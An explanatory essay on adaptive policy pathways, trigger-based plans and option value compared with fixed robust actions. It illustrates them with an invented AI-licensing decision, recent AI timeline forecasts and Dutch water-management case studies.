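# Adaptive Pathways and Trigger-Based Policies in AI Governance, Compared with Fixed Robust Actions

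## What is the choice between a fixed robust action and an adaptive plan?

Governments and companies often have to make long-lasting decisions without knowing how the future will turn out. They can choose a fixed robust action, which performs acceptably in all or most of the scenarios considered and which they don't plan to change later. Or they can choose an adaptive plan, which combines actions to take now, further actions prepared for later, and monitoring to determine when to switch. Researchers in the Netherlands developed adaptive planning into a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways and tried it on the Rhine delta, where the future climate is uncertain. Some AI developers' promises and some AI laws are similar, in that they require certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

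### One decision, three futures

Suppose a legislature must decide how strictly to license the most capable AI models and has three bills to choose from. The light bill makes developers register each model and report serious incidents. The middle bill also requires independent evaluators to test each model before release. Under the strict bill, nobody may train a model above a certain size without a regulator's permission.

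The best bill depends on how AI develops. Progress may be slow, with mostly familiar harms such as fraud and bad advice. A strict licence would then mainly keep useful products off the market. Progress may instead be fast, with AI systems taking over much of the research that produces better AI systems, and dangerous abilities appearing within months, too quickly for legislators to pass a new law. Or dangerous abilities may spread to small, cheap models that anyone can run, in which case a licence for the largest models would miss most of the danger.

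These invented scores out of ten illustrate the comparison. A score below five is unacceptable. The numbers in brackets are regrets, explained below.

| Bill | Slow progress | Fast progress | Danger in small models | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9 (0) | 1 (8) | 5 (1) | 8 |
| Middle | 7 (2) | 5 (4) | 6 (0) | 4 |
| Strict | 3 (6) | 9 (0) | 3 (3) | 6 |

The simplest way to decide is to plan for the most likely future. Legislators who expect slow progress pass the light bill, which scores nine if progress is slow and one if it is fast.

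They could instead look for a bill that is acceptable in all three futures. Only the middle bill never scores below five, so it is the robust choice, although it is the best bill in only one future.

Regret is another way to compare the bills. It is the gap, in a given scenario, between the value of an option and the value of the best option for that scenario. If V(a, s) is the value of action a in scenario s, then the regret of a in s is the highest value that any available action reaches in s, minus V(a, s). The light bill has a regret of eight under fast progress, because it scores one there and the strict bill scores nine. The middle bill does best on this measure too, since its largest regret is the smallest of the three. But the two tests can give different results. If the threshold for acceptability rises from five to six, no bill meets it in every future, while the middle bill still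 has the smallest largest regret.

A low-regret action has small regret in every scenario considered, which is a stricter requirement than robustness. The middle bill has four points of regret under fast progress, so it does not really qualify. Hiring and training model evaluators probably would qualify, because the legislature would waste only a modest budget if progress were slow, and the middle and strict bills both need evaluators.

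A third way to decide is to start with one bill and write down the conditions for changing it. The legislature passes the middle bill, with a clause that brings strict licensing into force if independent evaluators find that AI progress at a leading developer has reached twice its historical pace. The pace of progress is a signpost, a quantity that officials monitor to see whether the plan still works. Twice the historical pace is the trigger, the level at which a pre-specified response is due.

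Dewar gives an everyday example in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Someone plans a quiet dinner outdoors, and the morning forecast is for rain in the evening. The forecast is the signpost, and the host can postpone the dinner or move it inside. This works because the forecast comes hours before the guests arrive and the dining room is free. A licensing regime needs more preparation. In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker (2014) has planners do the studies, the design work, and the political and financial planning in advance, and keep the results ready in case the trigger event occurs.

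If the switch works, the country gets the middle bill's seven under slow progress and close to the strict bill's nine under fast progress. If progress is fast but the evaluators' finding comes too late, or ministers refuse to act on it, the country gets the middle bill's five. It pays for the monitoring whether or not the switch works.

Even a fixed law can change, because a later legislature can always amend it. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) note in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* that policymakers usually do respond to new situations, but ad hoc. The makers of an adaptive plan instead choose the signpost, the trigger and the response beforehand, while they still have time to prepare them.

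### Why AI counts as deeply uncertain

If the legislators could put reliable probabilities on the three futures, they could weight each bill's scores by those probabilities, add them up, and pass the bill with the highest total. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely each future is, or how to value the outcomes, so they cannot do this calculation.

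Walker divides uncertainty into four levels. At level one, people acknowledge some uncertainty but do not measure it, and at level two, statistics describe it well enough. At level three, planners can list the plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them. At level four, they know only that they do not know. Walker reserves the term "deep uncertainty" for level four, although people who can list the futures but cannot agree on the probabilities would seem to meet the definition too. In Walker's view, a static robust plan works best at level three, where the list of futures is good enough to test a plan against, and level four generally calls for a plan that can change. The licensing table is a level-three exercise because it shows that the middle bill is robust against three futures that somebody listed.

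The disagreement about probabilities is easy to show for AI. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast that sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

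The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, gives a much slower forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' median figures of 80% and 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is below the bottom of the AI Futures range for a date more than a decade earlier.

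The two groups define the AI they are forecasting somewhat differently. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures forecasters set no such cost limit, but they require AI to be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their date is earlier even though they require more skill, so the definitions cannot explain much of the gap.

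Timing explains more of it, because the institute's survey closed six months before METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, issued a report on the AI developer Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders cannot check this properly, since Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. A legislature with a trigger at a twofold speedup would therefore not have known for certain whether development had reached it.

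Lifland and colleagues' own model did badly on this evidence. They take METR's figures to imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by that date at less than 4%. They have looked for the error but have no strong conclusion about its source. This is uncertainty about how the system works, the first item in the definition, and it exists within a single team that studies the question full time.

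Forecasts also move quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter, and the November jump followed. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025. By October 2026 he said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

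The wording of a question can shift a forecast about AI by decades. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and they answered 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they answered 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports both figures and adds that the survey team could not explain why they differ so much.

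There is some evidence on whose forecasts to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, experts somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. That is a reason to discount the slow forecast, but a weaker reason to accept the fast one, because a good score over 18 months is little evidence of how well someone can forecast a feedback loop that may only just have begun. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews expert opinion and finds no group's forecasts especially reliable.

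Even if people agreed more about dates, they could still disagree about the third item in the definition, the value of outcomes. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The two groups presumably disagree both about what will happen and about what would be good.

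Waiting for forecasters to agree is therefore a weak policy. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues, without reference to AI, that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is this deep. The blogger thezvi takes a similar position on AI in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and he rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they take longer. Of the three bills, only the middle one comes close to avoiding both problems, and it barely does so if progress is fast.

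### Where the idea came from

The idea of keeping policy open to correction is much older than AI. Haasnoot and colleagues trace it to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that policies should be treated as experiments, so that people keep learning from and adjusting them. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead and his co-authors proposed judging a strategy under uncertainty by how many options it keeps open. By that standard a robust first step is a flexible one, which is nearly the opposite of an action that is robust because it never has to change. In 1980 David Collingridge wrote about technologies still under development, whose side effects nobody can yet know. He wanted correctable decisions and extensive monitoring. His problem is the closest of the three to the licensing legislature's.

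The use of signposts in adaptive planning came from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a method that the research organisation RAND developed over four years of work for the US Army. The planner takes an existing plan, identifies the assumptions it cannot work without, and watches for signposts, which are signs that one of those assumptions is failing. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) includes triggers for contingency plans and limits beyond which the whole policy needs to be reassessed.

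Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) gave the general argument for adaptive policy. They wrote that when many scenarios are plausible, it may be impossible to construct a single static policy that performs well in all of them, and that new information will probably resolve the uncertainty over time. Either premise can be false. A planner who does find one action that performs well in every scenario has little need of triggers, and triggers are of no use if the information arrives after the damage. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which of these premises holds.

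It is hard to show whether adaptive planning works better in practice. Dewar and colleagues, quoted by Haasnoot and colleagues, point out that following a single plan over the years cannot prove the worth of the method behind it unless a competing plan runs in parallel. A country cannot make that comparison for licensing, because it cannot run two regimes over the same future.

### How far the two approaches overlap

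An adaptive plan normally begins with low-regret actions. In Walker's approach, planners strengthen the basic plan before they set any triggers. They reduce the harm from likely weaknesses, hedge against uncertain ones, seize likely opportunities, and try to shape outside events in the plan's favour. They take these actions immediately, and Walker describes this as raising the plan's static robustness. The legislature in the example might pay for its evaluators now and require developers to protect their models against theft, whatever it decides about licences.

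Fixed actions also have a place in adaptive planning. In an example from Haasnoot and colleagues, a planner has four actions to choose from, two of which should meet the targets for a hundred years in every climate scenario. The planner could pick one of those two and never switch. The other routes are still worth considering because costs and side effects differ, and a cheaper action can be worth the risk that it will need replacing.

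The two camps can agree on the evaluators, and usually on much more. They disagree about how much to settle now and how much to leave to triggers. In the licensing case, the main disagreement is whether to enact the strict bill now. Someone who fears fast progress wants it in force today, because there may be no time to act between the trigger reading and the harm. Someone who expects slow progress would keep it in reserve, because they expect enacting it now to lead to six points of regret.

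## How is an adaptive pathways plan built?

Planners using dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP) list their possible actions and work out how long each one would keep meeting the plan's objectives. They arrange the actions into alternative sequences, called pathways, start on the pathways they prefer, and monitor for signs that the next action is due. Haasnoot and colleagues built DAPP in 2013 by merging two older methods, Adaptive Policymaking and Adaptation Pathways.

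### The two parent methods

In Adaptive Policymaking, Walker's approach, planners strengthen one basic plan and then prepare a response to each trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that the method has no clear guidance on how to find a plan's weak points or in what order to take actions. It also does not cover how to choose between hedging against a weakness now and monitoring it to respond later. This is a serious gap because the legislature in the licensing example has to make that choice about fast AI progress.

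Adaptation Pathways came from computer simulation of rivers. Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas*, tested the method on the Waas, an imaginary stretch of river based on a branch of the Rhine. They used a simple, fast model to simulate the river a hundred years at a time, recorded when each policy first failed to meet its targets, and then tried the other policies from that point.

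The inputs to the Waas model were transient scenarios, which are year-by-year histories of a possible future, with floods and dry summers in a particular order. Planners had more often compared snapshots of one or two future years, but a snapshot of 2050 can't show that a policy failed during a run of dry summers in the 2030s. In the Waas, natural climate variability seemed to matter more for decisions than climate change did.

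The resulting map of pathways shows a decision maker many routes, but not how to turn one into a plan. The method also gives little help in finding promising sequences when there are many possible actions. DAPP takes the sequences and their timing from Adaptation Pathways, and the types of action, the triggers and the monitoring from Adaptive Policymaking.

### From tipping point to decision node

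Planners first need to identify an action's adaptation tipping point, the condition under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, applied the idea to Dutch water management. They started from the effects of climate change, whereas studies of this kind usually start from climate scenarios and work towards the effects.

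For a dike, this means first asking how much sea-level rise it can withstand, and then when the sea might rise that far. New climate scenarios change only the second answer. According to Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, the Dutch wanted a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios because new ones had forced them to change regulations and update existing plans.

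The same approach would suit an AI law, because forecasts of AI progress shifted by years during 2026. If the legislature raises its pass mark from five to six, the middle bill reaches its tipping point when progress becomes fast, in whatever year that happens.

An action's sell-by date is when it reaches its tipping point, and this date differs between scenarios. Suppose a dike is high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. Its sell-by date is 50 years away if the sea rises one centimetre a year, and 25 years away if it rises two.

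The planners can't wait until then to order a higher dike. The lead time is the time between deciding on a response and the response taking effect. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and Walker (2012), in *Designing Adaptive Policy Pathways for Sustainable Water Management under Uncertainty*, note that most actions have one, and that planners need to set the triggers accordingly. CoastAdapt, an Australian guide to coastal adaptation, also tells planners to consider lead times when they set thresholds. Subtracting the lead time gives the decision node, which is the latest moment to decide on the next action:

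decision node = sell-by date − lead time

If the higher dike takes 15 years to design, finance and build, the decision node is 35 years away when the sea rises slowly and 10 years away when it rises fast.

Since the planners don't know how fast the sea will rise, they use its level as a signpost. At the decision node, it will have risen by 35 centimetres in the slow scenario and by 20 centimetres in the fast one. A trigger of 35 centimetres is too late if the rise is fast. The sea reaches that level after 17.5 years and the new dike is ready 15 years later, when the old one has already been too low for 7.5 years. A trigger of 20 centimetres avoids this, but if the rise is slow, the country gets its new dike 15 years before it needs one. Planners can do better than either fixed trigger if they also monitor how fast the sea is rising.

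A trigger therefore has to come before the tipping point, and the two are easy to confuse. The diagram in *Responding to change*, from New Zealand's Otago Regional Council, labels the trigger separately from the threshold at which conditions become unacceptable. It also includes a signal, which indicates that the current approach is under strain.

A real river has no single rate of change, so planners estimate sell-by dates by running many simulations. For the Waas, Haasnoot and colleagues used three climate scenarios with ten versions of the weather for each, which gave every action 30 sell-by dates. They put each action's median date on their map.

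Haasnoot and colleagues argue in the 2013 paper that such rough dates are enough, for example that an action will last about 50 years on average, at least 40 and at most 60. That is good enough for drawing a map, but basing a decision node on an average or a median is risky, because in about half of the simulations an action has already failed by its median sell-by date. With a lead time of 15 years, a planner who relies on the average decides in year 35, and one who prepares for the earliest failure decides in year 25.

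### Actions taken now and actions held back

Adaptive Policymaking has four types of action that planners take at the start to strengthen the plan, and four responses that they use only if a trigger is reached. The invented examples in this table refer to the middle licensing bill, which requires independent tests before an AI model is released.

| Type | When | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
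| Mitigating | Now | Reduce a likely harm of the plan | Pay part of the testing costs of small developers |
| Hedging | Now | Spread or reduce an uncertain harm | Test a sample of small models, in case danger spreads to them |
| Seizing | Now | Use a likely opportunity | Accept good tests that developers already run |
| Shaping | Now | Make success more likely or failure less likely | Fund research into better tests |
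| Defensive | On a trigger | Clarify or protect the plan without changing it | Publish guidance if developers misread the rules |
| Corrective | On a trigger | Adjust the plan | Bring in strict licensing if progress doubles in pace |
| Capitalizing | On a trigger | Use an opportunity to improve the plan | Require more frequent tests if they become cheap |
| Reassessment | On a trigger | Start again after a critical assumption has failed | Redesign the law if most of the danger comes from models outside it |

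Mitigating and hedging actions differ only in how sure the planners are that the harm will occur. The difference between a corrective action and a reassessment matters more in practice. Planners can prepare a corrective action fully in advance, including the draft regulation and the budget. A reassessment requires them to analyse the problem again, and whatever action they then choose has its own lead time. If every trigger in a plan leads to a reassessment, the government has committed to little more than further analysis.

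Haasnoot and colleagues kept most of these types in DAPP. Planners use them in step three to look for a wide range of actions and in step seven to prepare responses.

### The ten steps

| Step | What planners start from | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the situation | The system, the objectives and the constraints | A definition of success with measurable targets, and a list of the major uncertainties |
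| 2. Analyse the problem | The targets, and scenarios without any new policy | Gaps between targets and results, with the vulnerabilities and opportunities behind them |
| 3. Identify actions | The vulnerabilities and opportunities | A wide range of possible actions |
| 4. Evaluate the actions | The effects of each action in each scenario | Scorecards, sell-by dates, and a shorter list of promising actions |
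| 5. Assemble pathways | The promising actions and their sell-by dates | A map of the sensible sequences that meet the targets |
| 6. Choose preferred pathways | The map, and the values of different groups | Two to four preferred pathways |
| 7. Prepare for contingencies | The preferred pathways and the ways they could go wrong | Contingency actions, signposts and triggers |
| 8. Write the plan | The results of all earlier steps | Actions for now, measures that keep options open, postponed decisions, and a monitoring system |
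| 9. Implement | The written plan | The first actions, under way |
| 10. Monitor | Readings of the signposts | Decisions to start, alter, stop or expand actions |

Planners may have to go through steps three to five several times, because an action that removes one weakness can create another that requires new actions.

The targets from step one affect every later step, because an action has a sell-by date only in relation to a target. Policymakers sometimes prefer vague targets, which make it hard to tell whether an action has failed. An AI law that requires "acceptable" risk would have this problem, since nobody could say when the law had reached its tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest working out the pathways for several versions of the target, so that people can compare the consequences and discuss which version they want.

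In step six, planners choose pathways that suit people with different values. If all the preferred pathways begin with the same action, people who disagree about the distant future can still agree on what to do first. Haasnoot and colleagues call such an action socially robust.

### How to read the metro map

Planners usually draw the pathways from step five like a metro map. Haasnoot and colleagues found this form in 61% of the pathway drawings they analysed for their 2024 review. Time runs from left to right, and each action has its own coloured line. A terminal station marks the action's tipping point, and transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another action. Every route on the map meets a minimum standard, such as a legal norm for flood safety.

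The earlier example of a planner with four possible actions comes from a map of this kind in the 2013 paper, which covers a hundred years. The current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Planners can then transfer to any of the four actions:

- Actions A and D meet the targets for the full hundred years in all climate scenarios.
- Action B reaches its tipping point after about five more years, and planners then have to transfer to A, C or D.
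- Action C also lasts the full hundred years, except in scenario X, where planners have to transfer to A, B or D. Since B lasts such a short time by itself, it presumably works here as an addition to C.

There are nine possible routes, and a scorecard next to the map compares their costs and effects. The options for keeping the Waas navigable in dry periods follow a similar pattern. Haasnoot and colleagues found that small ships and large-scale dredging met the target in every simulation, while small-scale dredging failed under the most extreme climate change. Someone who chooses small-scale dredging or action C takes a risk, because it may well keep meeting the target, but they need to be ready to transfer to another action if it doesn't.

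Haasnoot and colleagues warn that Action B may be ineffective because planners need another action so soon. However, lead times can make B more attractive. Suppose A takes six years to put in place. The current policy fails in year four, so the decision node for A was two years ago (4 − 6 = −2). If the planners can introduce B before year four, it lasts until about year nine, and the decision node for A moves to year three (9 − 6 = 3). B then gives them time to put A in place without missing the targets in the meantime.

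The transfer stations on the map show when the next action has to be working. Planners need to calculate separately when to decide on it, which is easy to overlook. The map also works best with one main objective. With two or more, actions that serve one objective can rule out actions that serve another, as happened at the IJsselmeer.

### The IJsselmeer as a worked example

Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated the ten steps on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake separated from the sea by a dam. The IJssel, a branch of the Rhine, fills the lake with fresh water, which large parts of the country use in dry periods.

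They defined success as a hundred years with no floods and no more than about one water shortage every ten years. The plan also had to avoid harming nature. Their scenarios for 2100 ranged from slightly wetter summers to 19% less summer rain, with a sea-level rise of 35 to 85 centimetres and a population of 12 or 24 million, compared with 16 million at the time. In these scenarios, the country would need more water from the lake and face a greater risk of flooding.

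The government could use less water, or store more by raising the lake's level in spring or letting it fall further during a drought. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated how long each freshwater action would be enough. In the table, 0 is the lowest relative cost and ++ the highest.

| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible water levels | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Send more Rhine water into the IJssel during droughts | 2040 | 0 |
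| Raise the lake to +0.1 m | 2050–2060 | 0 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | + |
| Let the lake fall to −0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | + |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | + |
| Let the lake fall to −0.8 m in dry periods | 2100 | ++ |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | ++ |
| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | ++ |
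| Turn farmland into nature or urban areas | After 2100 | + |

They expected the current policy to last about 30 years, and improvements to add roughly ten more. Thirty years from 2013 is 2043, which is later than the table's date for the improved version with flexible levels. The figures are consistent only if the count starts around 2000.

The scorecard has columns for safety, fresh water, nature and shipping, but none for farmers' livelihoods. On those columns, along with cost and how long each action lasts, turning farmland into nature or urban areas looks like the best choice. It lasts beyond 2100, costs less than the largest rise in the lake level, and is good for nature. People who care about farming would still have good reason to reject it.

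In step five, Haasnoot and colleagues removed sequences they considered illogical. They ruled out starting with one of the large actions, because it might prove unnecessary and the government could still take it later. That makes sense for a lake where the need grows over decades, but not for strict AI licensing if AI may advance too fast for governments to respond later.

To choose preferred pathways, Haasnoot and colleagues imagined three types of people. One trusts government to control the water and prefers to manage the lake's level. Another puts the environment and equity first, and prefers to change crops or move the farming. The third relies on markets and technology, and prefers efficient water use and drought-tolerant crops. Their pathways overlap but diverge at three points: after the current policy, after the rise to +0.1 m, and after more efficient water use. Haasnoot and colleagues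 suggest a combined route, starting with more efficient water use, followed by the small rise. The government could later choose between a larger rise and different crops.

The final plan begins with two modest actions. The government introduces flexible water levels, for example by letting the lake drop outside the growing season. The regions use water more efficiently, for example by keeping salty groundwater in a separate area so that they need less fresh water to flush it away.

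The plan postpones a large rise in the lake's water level. This is the preferred long-term action for flood safety, because a higher lake can drain into the rising sea by gravity, but the country won't need it before 2080. If new dikes and sluices took 20 years to build, the decision node would be around 2060.

Building houses on low ground beside the lake could make the rise impossible long before then. The plan therefore includes spatial planning rules now, such as allowing only buildings that can adapt to higher water outside the ring of dikes. The government could also protect the area by installing large pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, but it would then have to give up the freshwater actions that raise the level, and with them the largest source of extra storage for droughts.

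Other preparations keep further options open. The government can fund research into crops that tolerate salt or drought. When it replaces old sluices and dams, it can build the new ones to cope with higher or lower lake levels. Haasnoot and colleagues also want plans for the larger actions to be ready before the next dry year, when the public is more likely to support them.

They suggest monitoring the sea level, the climate, land use and people's views on acceptable risk. They propose the area of farmland and the types of crops as a trigger for changes in water demand, because both change slowly and are easy to measure. If the government wants farmers to change crops, it can offer subsidies, or limit the water supply and make farmers responsible for finding enough. If a higher lake level floods the shallows where birds and fish live, the government can build new shallow zones and islands.

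Haasnoot and colleagues describe the case as illustrative, with many simplifying assumptions. They had no fast model of the lower Rhine delta, so they relied on expert judgement, earlier studies and preliminary model results for 2050 and 2100, and assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. That assumption removes the dry spells and lucky years that had mattered in the Waas. They had no model results for the actions that reduce demand, so they estimated those effects with the regional water boards. They think better sell-by dates require computer simulation. The case therefore shows that planners can follow the ten steps, but it is weak evidence that the resulting plan would work. Haasnoot and colleagues report in their 2024 review that governments have fully implemented few such plans.

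The 2013 paper also reports newer model runs that changed the dates. In these runs, the pathways on the map appeared to limit shortages to about one in a hundred years, while the target allows one in ten. Under the actual target, the current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. The extra 20 years seem to come mostly from accepting more frequent shortages, and how many to accept is a political choice that belongs in step one.

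## When is an adaptive plan more robust than a fixed action?

The best adaptive plan is at least as good as the best fixed action if monitoring is free, the signals are accurate and early, somebody carries out the promised response, and the response is still possible by then. When these conditions fail, a fixed action can be much safer. In a hypothetical licensing example, a plan that starts with light rules has a better worst case than moderate rules only if the switch to strict rules succeeds at least 97% of the time when AI progress is fast.

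### The basic argument

A fixed action is an adaptive plan whose triggers never fire. A legislature that passes the middle bill and never changes it gets the same result as one that adds a trigger so high that no reading ever reaches it. Every fixed action is therefore on the list of possible adaptive plans, and the best option on a long list can't be worse than the best option on part of that list. If A is the set of fixed actions, P is the set of adaptive plans, and W is the score by which planners rank them, then

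highest W in P ≥ highest W in A

This is true whether planners rank options by worst case, largest regret or expected value. But the argument above shows only that some adaptive plan is at least as good as the best fixed action, and that plan may be one that never switches. Supporters of adaptive planning usually claim more. For example, Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, an overview of methods for decision making under deep uncertainty, describe flexibility as a key means of achieving robustness and expect static plans to fail, to cost too much to protect, or to miss opportunities.

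How much a planner gains from a plan that does switch depends on four conditions:

- The signal is true and early. The trigger fires if the danger is coming and not otherwise, and it fires at least one lead time before the harm.
- Somebody carries out the response. Ministers bring strict licensing into force even if developers and voters object.
- The response is still possible. A licence is of little use if developers have already published the dangerous models for anyone to download.
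- Watching doesn't cost too much. The evaluators' salaries, and the burden on the companies they inspect, are smaller than the expected gain from switching.

The danger in an adaptive plan is misjudging how well the first three conditions hold. A legislature may pass the light bill because it counts on switching to strict licensing later. If the switch fails and progress is fast, the country is left with light rules, although the legislature would have passed the middle bill if it had known the switch would fail. A planner who knew exactly how well the conditions held would risk only the money spent on monitoring, because they could ignore a worthless signal and choose the best fixed action.

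Triggers can also do harm before they fire. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk. A company deciding whether to build a data centre has to consider that strict licensing might come into force halfway through construction. A fixed law carries some of the same risk, since a later legislature can amend it. With a published trigger, the company at least knows what to watch.

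### The value of keeping options open

Option value is economists' term for what planners gain by postponing a choice they can't undo. Two papers introduced the idea to environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to preserve or develop land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

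Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents the simplest version of the model. A government can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. If it develops the land in the first period, the land stays developed in the second. The later benefits depend on an unknown fact θ, which the government learns at the start of the second period. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, and E for the average over the possible values of θ. The two first-period choices are then worth

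preserve: B₁(preserve) + E[max{B₂(preserve, θ), B₂(develop, θ)}]

develop: B₁(develop) + E[B₂(develop, θ)]

A government that ignores the chance to learn would pick its second-period action in advance, based on average benefits. It would replace the last part of the first line with max{E[B₂(preserve, θ)], E[B₂(develop, θ)]}. The difference between the two calculations is the option value:

option value = E[max{B₂(preserve, θ), B₂(develop, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(preserve, θ)], E[B₂(develop, θ)]}

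The value of learning θ before acting is never negative, because someone who picks the better action after learning θ does at least as well, on average, as someone who must pick one action for every θ.

Suppose a road through a forest brings 3 points in the first period and 10 in the second. The forest brings nothing in the first period, and in the second it is worth either 20 or 0, with equal chances. A government that uses averages expects 10 points from preserving the forest and 13 from the road, so it builds the road. If it waits, it keeps the forest when the forest is worth 20, and builds a road worth 10 when the forest is worth nothing. That gives 15 points on average, so waiting is better, and the option value is 15 − 10 = 5. Henry proved more generally that decision makers who replace uncertain values with their averages choose irreversible actions too often, even if they are indifferent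 to risk.

Waiting also means giving up the income a project would have earned in the meantime. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, investors should commit to an irreversible project only when that loss exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting. For the road, waiting loses 3 points and yields information worth 5, a net gain of 2. Economists have called both the 5 and the 2 "option value". Fisher argues that the two are formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning for someone who preserves from the net value of preserving. The net figure is the better one to quote when arguing for waiting, since it already counts the income given up.

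In the forest example, only building is irreversible. AI policy is harder because harm and regulation can both be irreversible. The OECD makes the general point that policy costs can be as irreversible as the loss of benefits, and gives the example of fishing fleets, which have no other use. If a developer publishes a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies, so a legislature that wants to keep its options open has a reason to act early. But it also has a reason to wait, because if strict licensing makes companies spend heavily on compliance or close down, a later legislature can't recover the money or the lost years of work. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and people on different sides of AI debates often have different views about which choice that is.

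The original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in a straight line. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends them and finds that uncertainty and learning favour flexibility more widely than economists had recognised. However, the result fails if people care strongly enough about having steady benefits over time.

Fisher's model also makes generous assumptions about learning. The government finds out everything at a known date, for free, and then acts immediately. If officials could learn about a technology only by letting people use it, they would learn nothing under a ban. And if the harm itself were the first sign of danger, officials who waited under light rules would find out too late to prevent it.

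### A numerical example

The next example uses the licensing decision again, with two futures and new invented scores. The scores can now be negative, because the harm from AI may exceed the benefits. The adaptive plan starts with light rules and switches to strict ones if a signal indicates fast progress.

| Rules | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | −40 |
| Middle | 4 | −5 |
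| Strict | −10 | 0 |
| Adaptive, if the signal is right | 9 | −4 |
| Adaptive, if the signal is wrong | −8 | −41 |

Monitoring takes one point off the score, so the adaptive plan scores 9 rather than 10 when progress is slow and there is no false alarm. After a false alarm, the country gets strict rules that it doesn't need. It still does slightly better than with strict rules from the start, because it had light rules for a while. When progress is fast and the switch works, the country loses a few points before the strict rules take effect. When the switch fails, the country has light rules throughout and also loses the point for monitoring.

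Let d be the detection rate, the chance that fast progress leads to strict rules in time, and let f be the false-alarm rate. The adaptive plan's averages are then

slow progress: 9(1 − f) − 8f = 9 − 17f

fast progress: −4d − 41(1 − d) = −41 + 37d

One legislature might compare the plans by their average score in the worse of the two scenarios. The middle rules score −5. The adaptive plan beats them only if −41 + 37d > −5, which requires a detection rate d above 36/37, or about 0.973. It also needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.82, which is easy to achieve. The required detection rate is so high because the adaptive plan scores only one point better than the middle rules when the switch works, but 36 points worse when it fails.

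In this example, d covers the response to the signal as well as the signal's quality. Suppose evaluators notice fast progress 99% of the time, ministers then act 99% of the time, and the action comes early enough 99% of the time. The product of these chances is about 97.0%, which is slightly too low.

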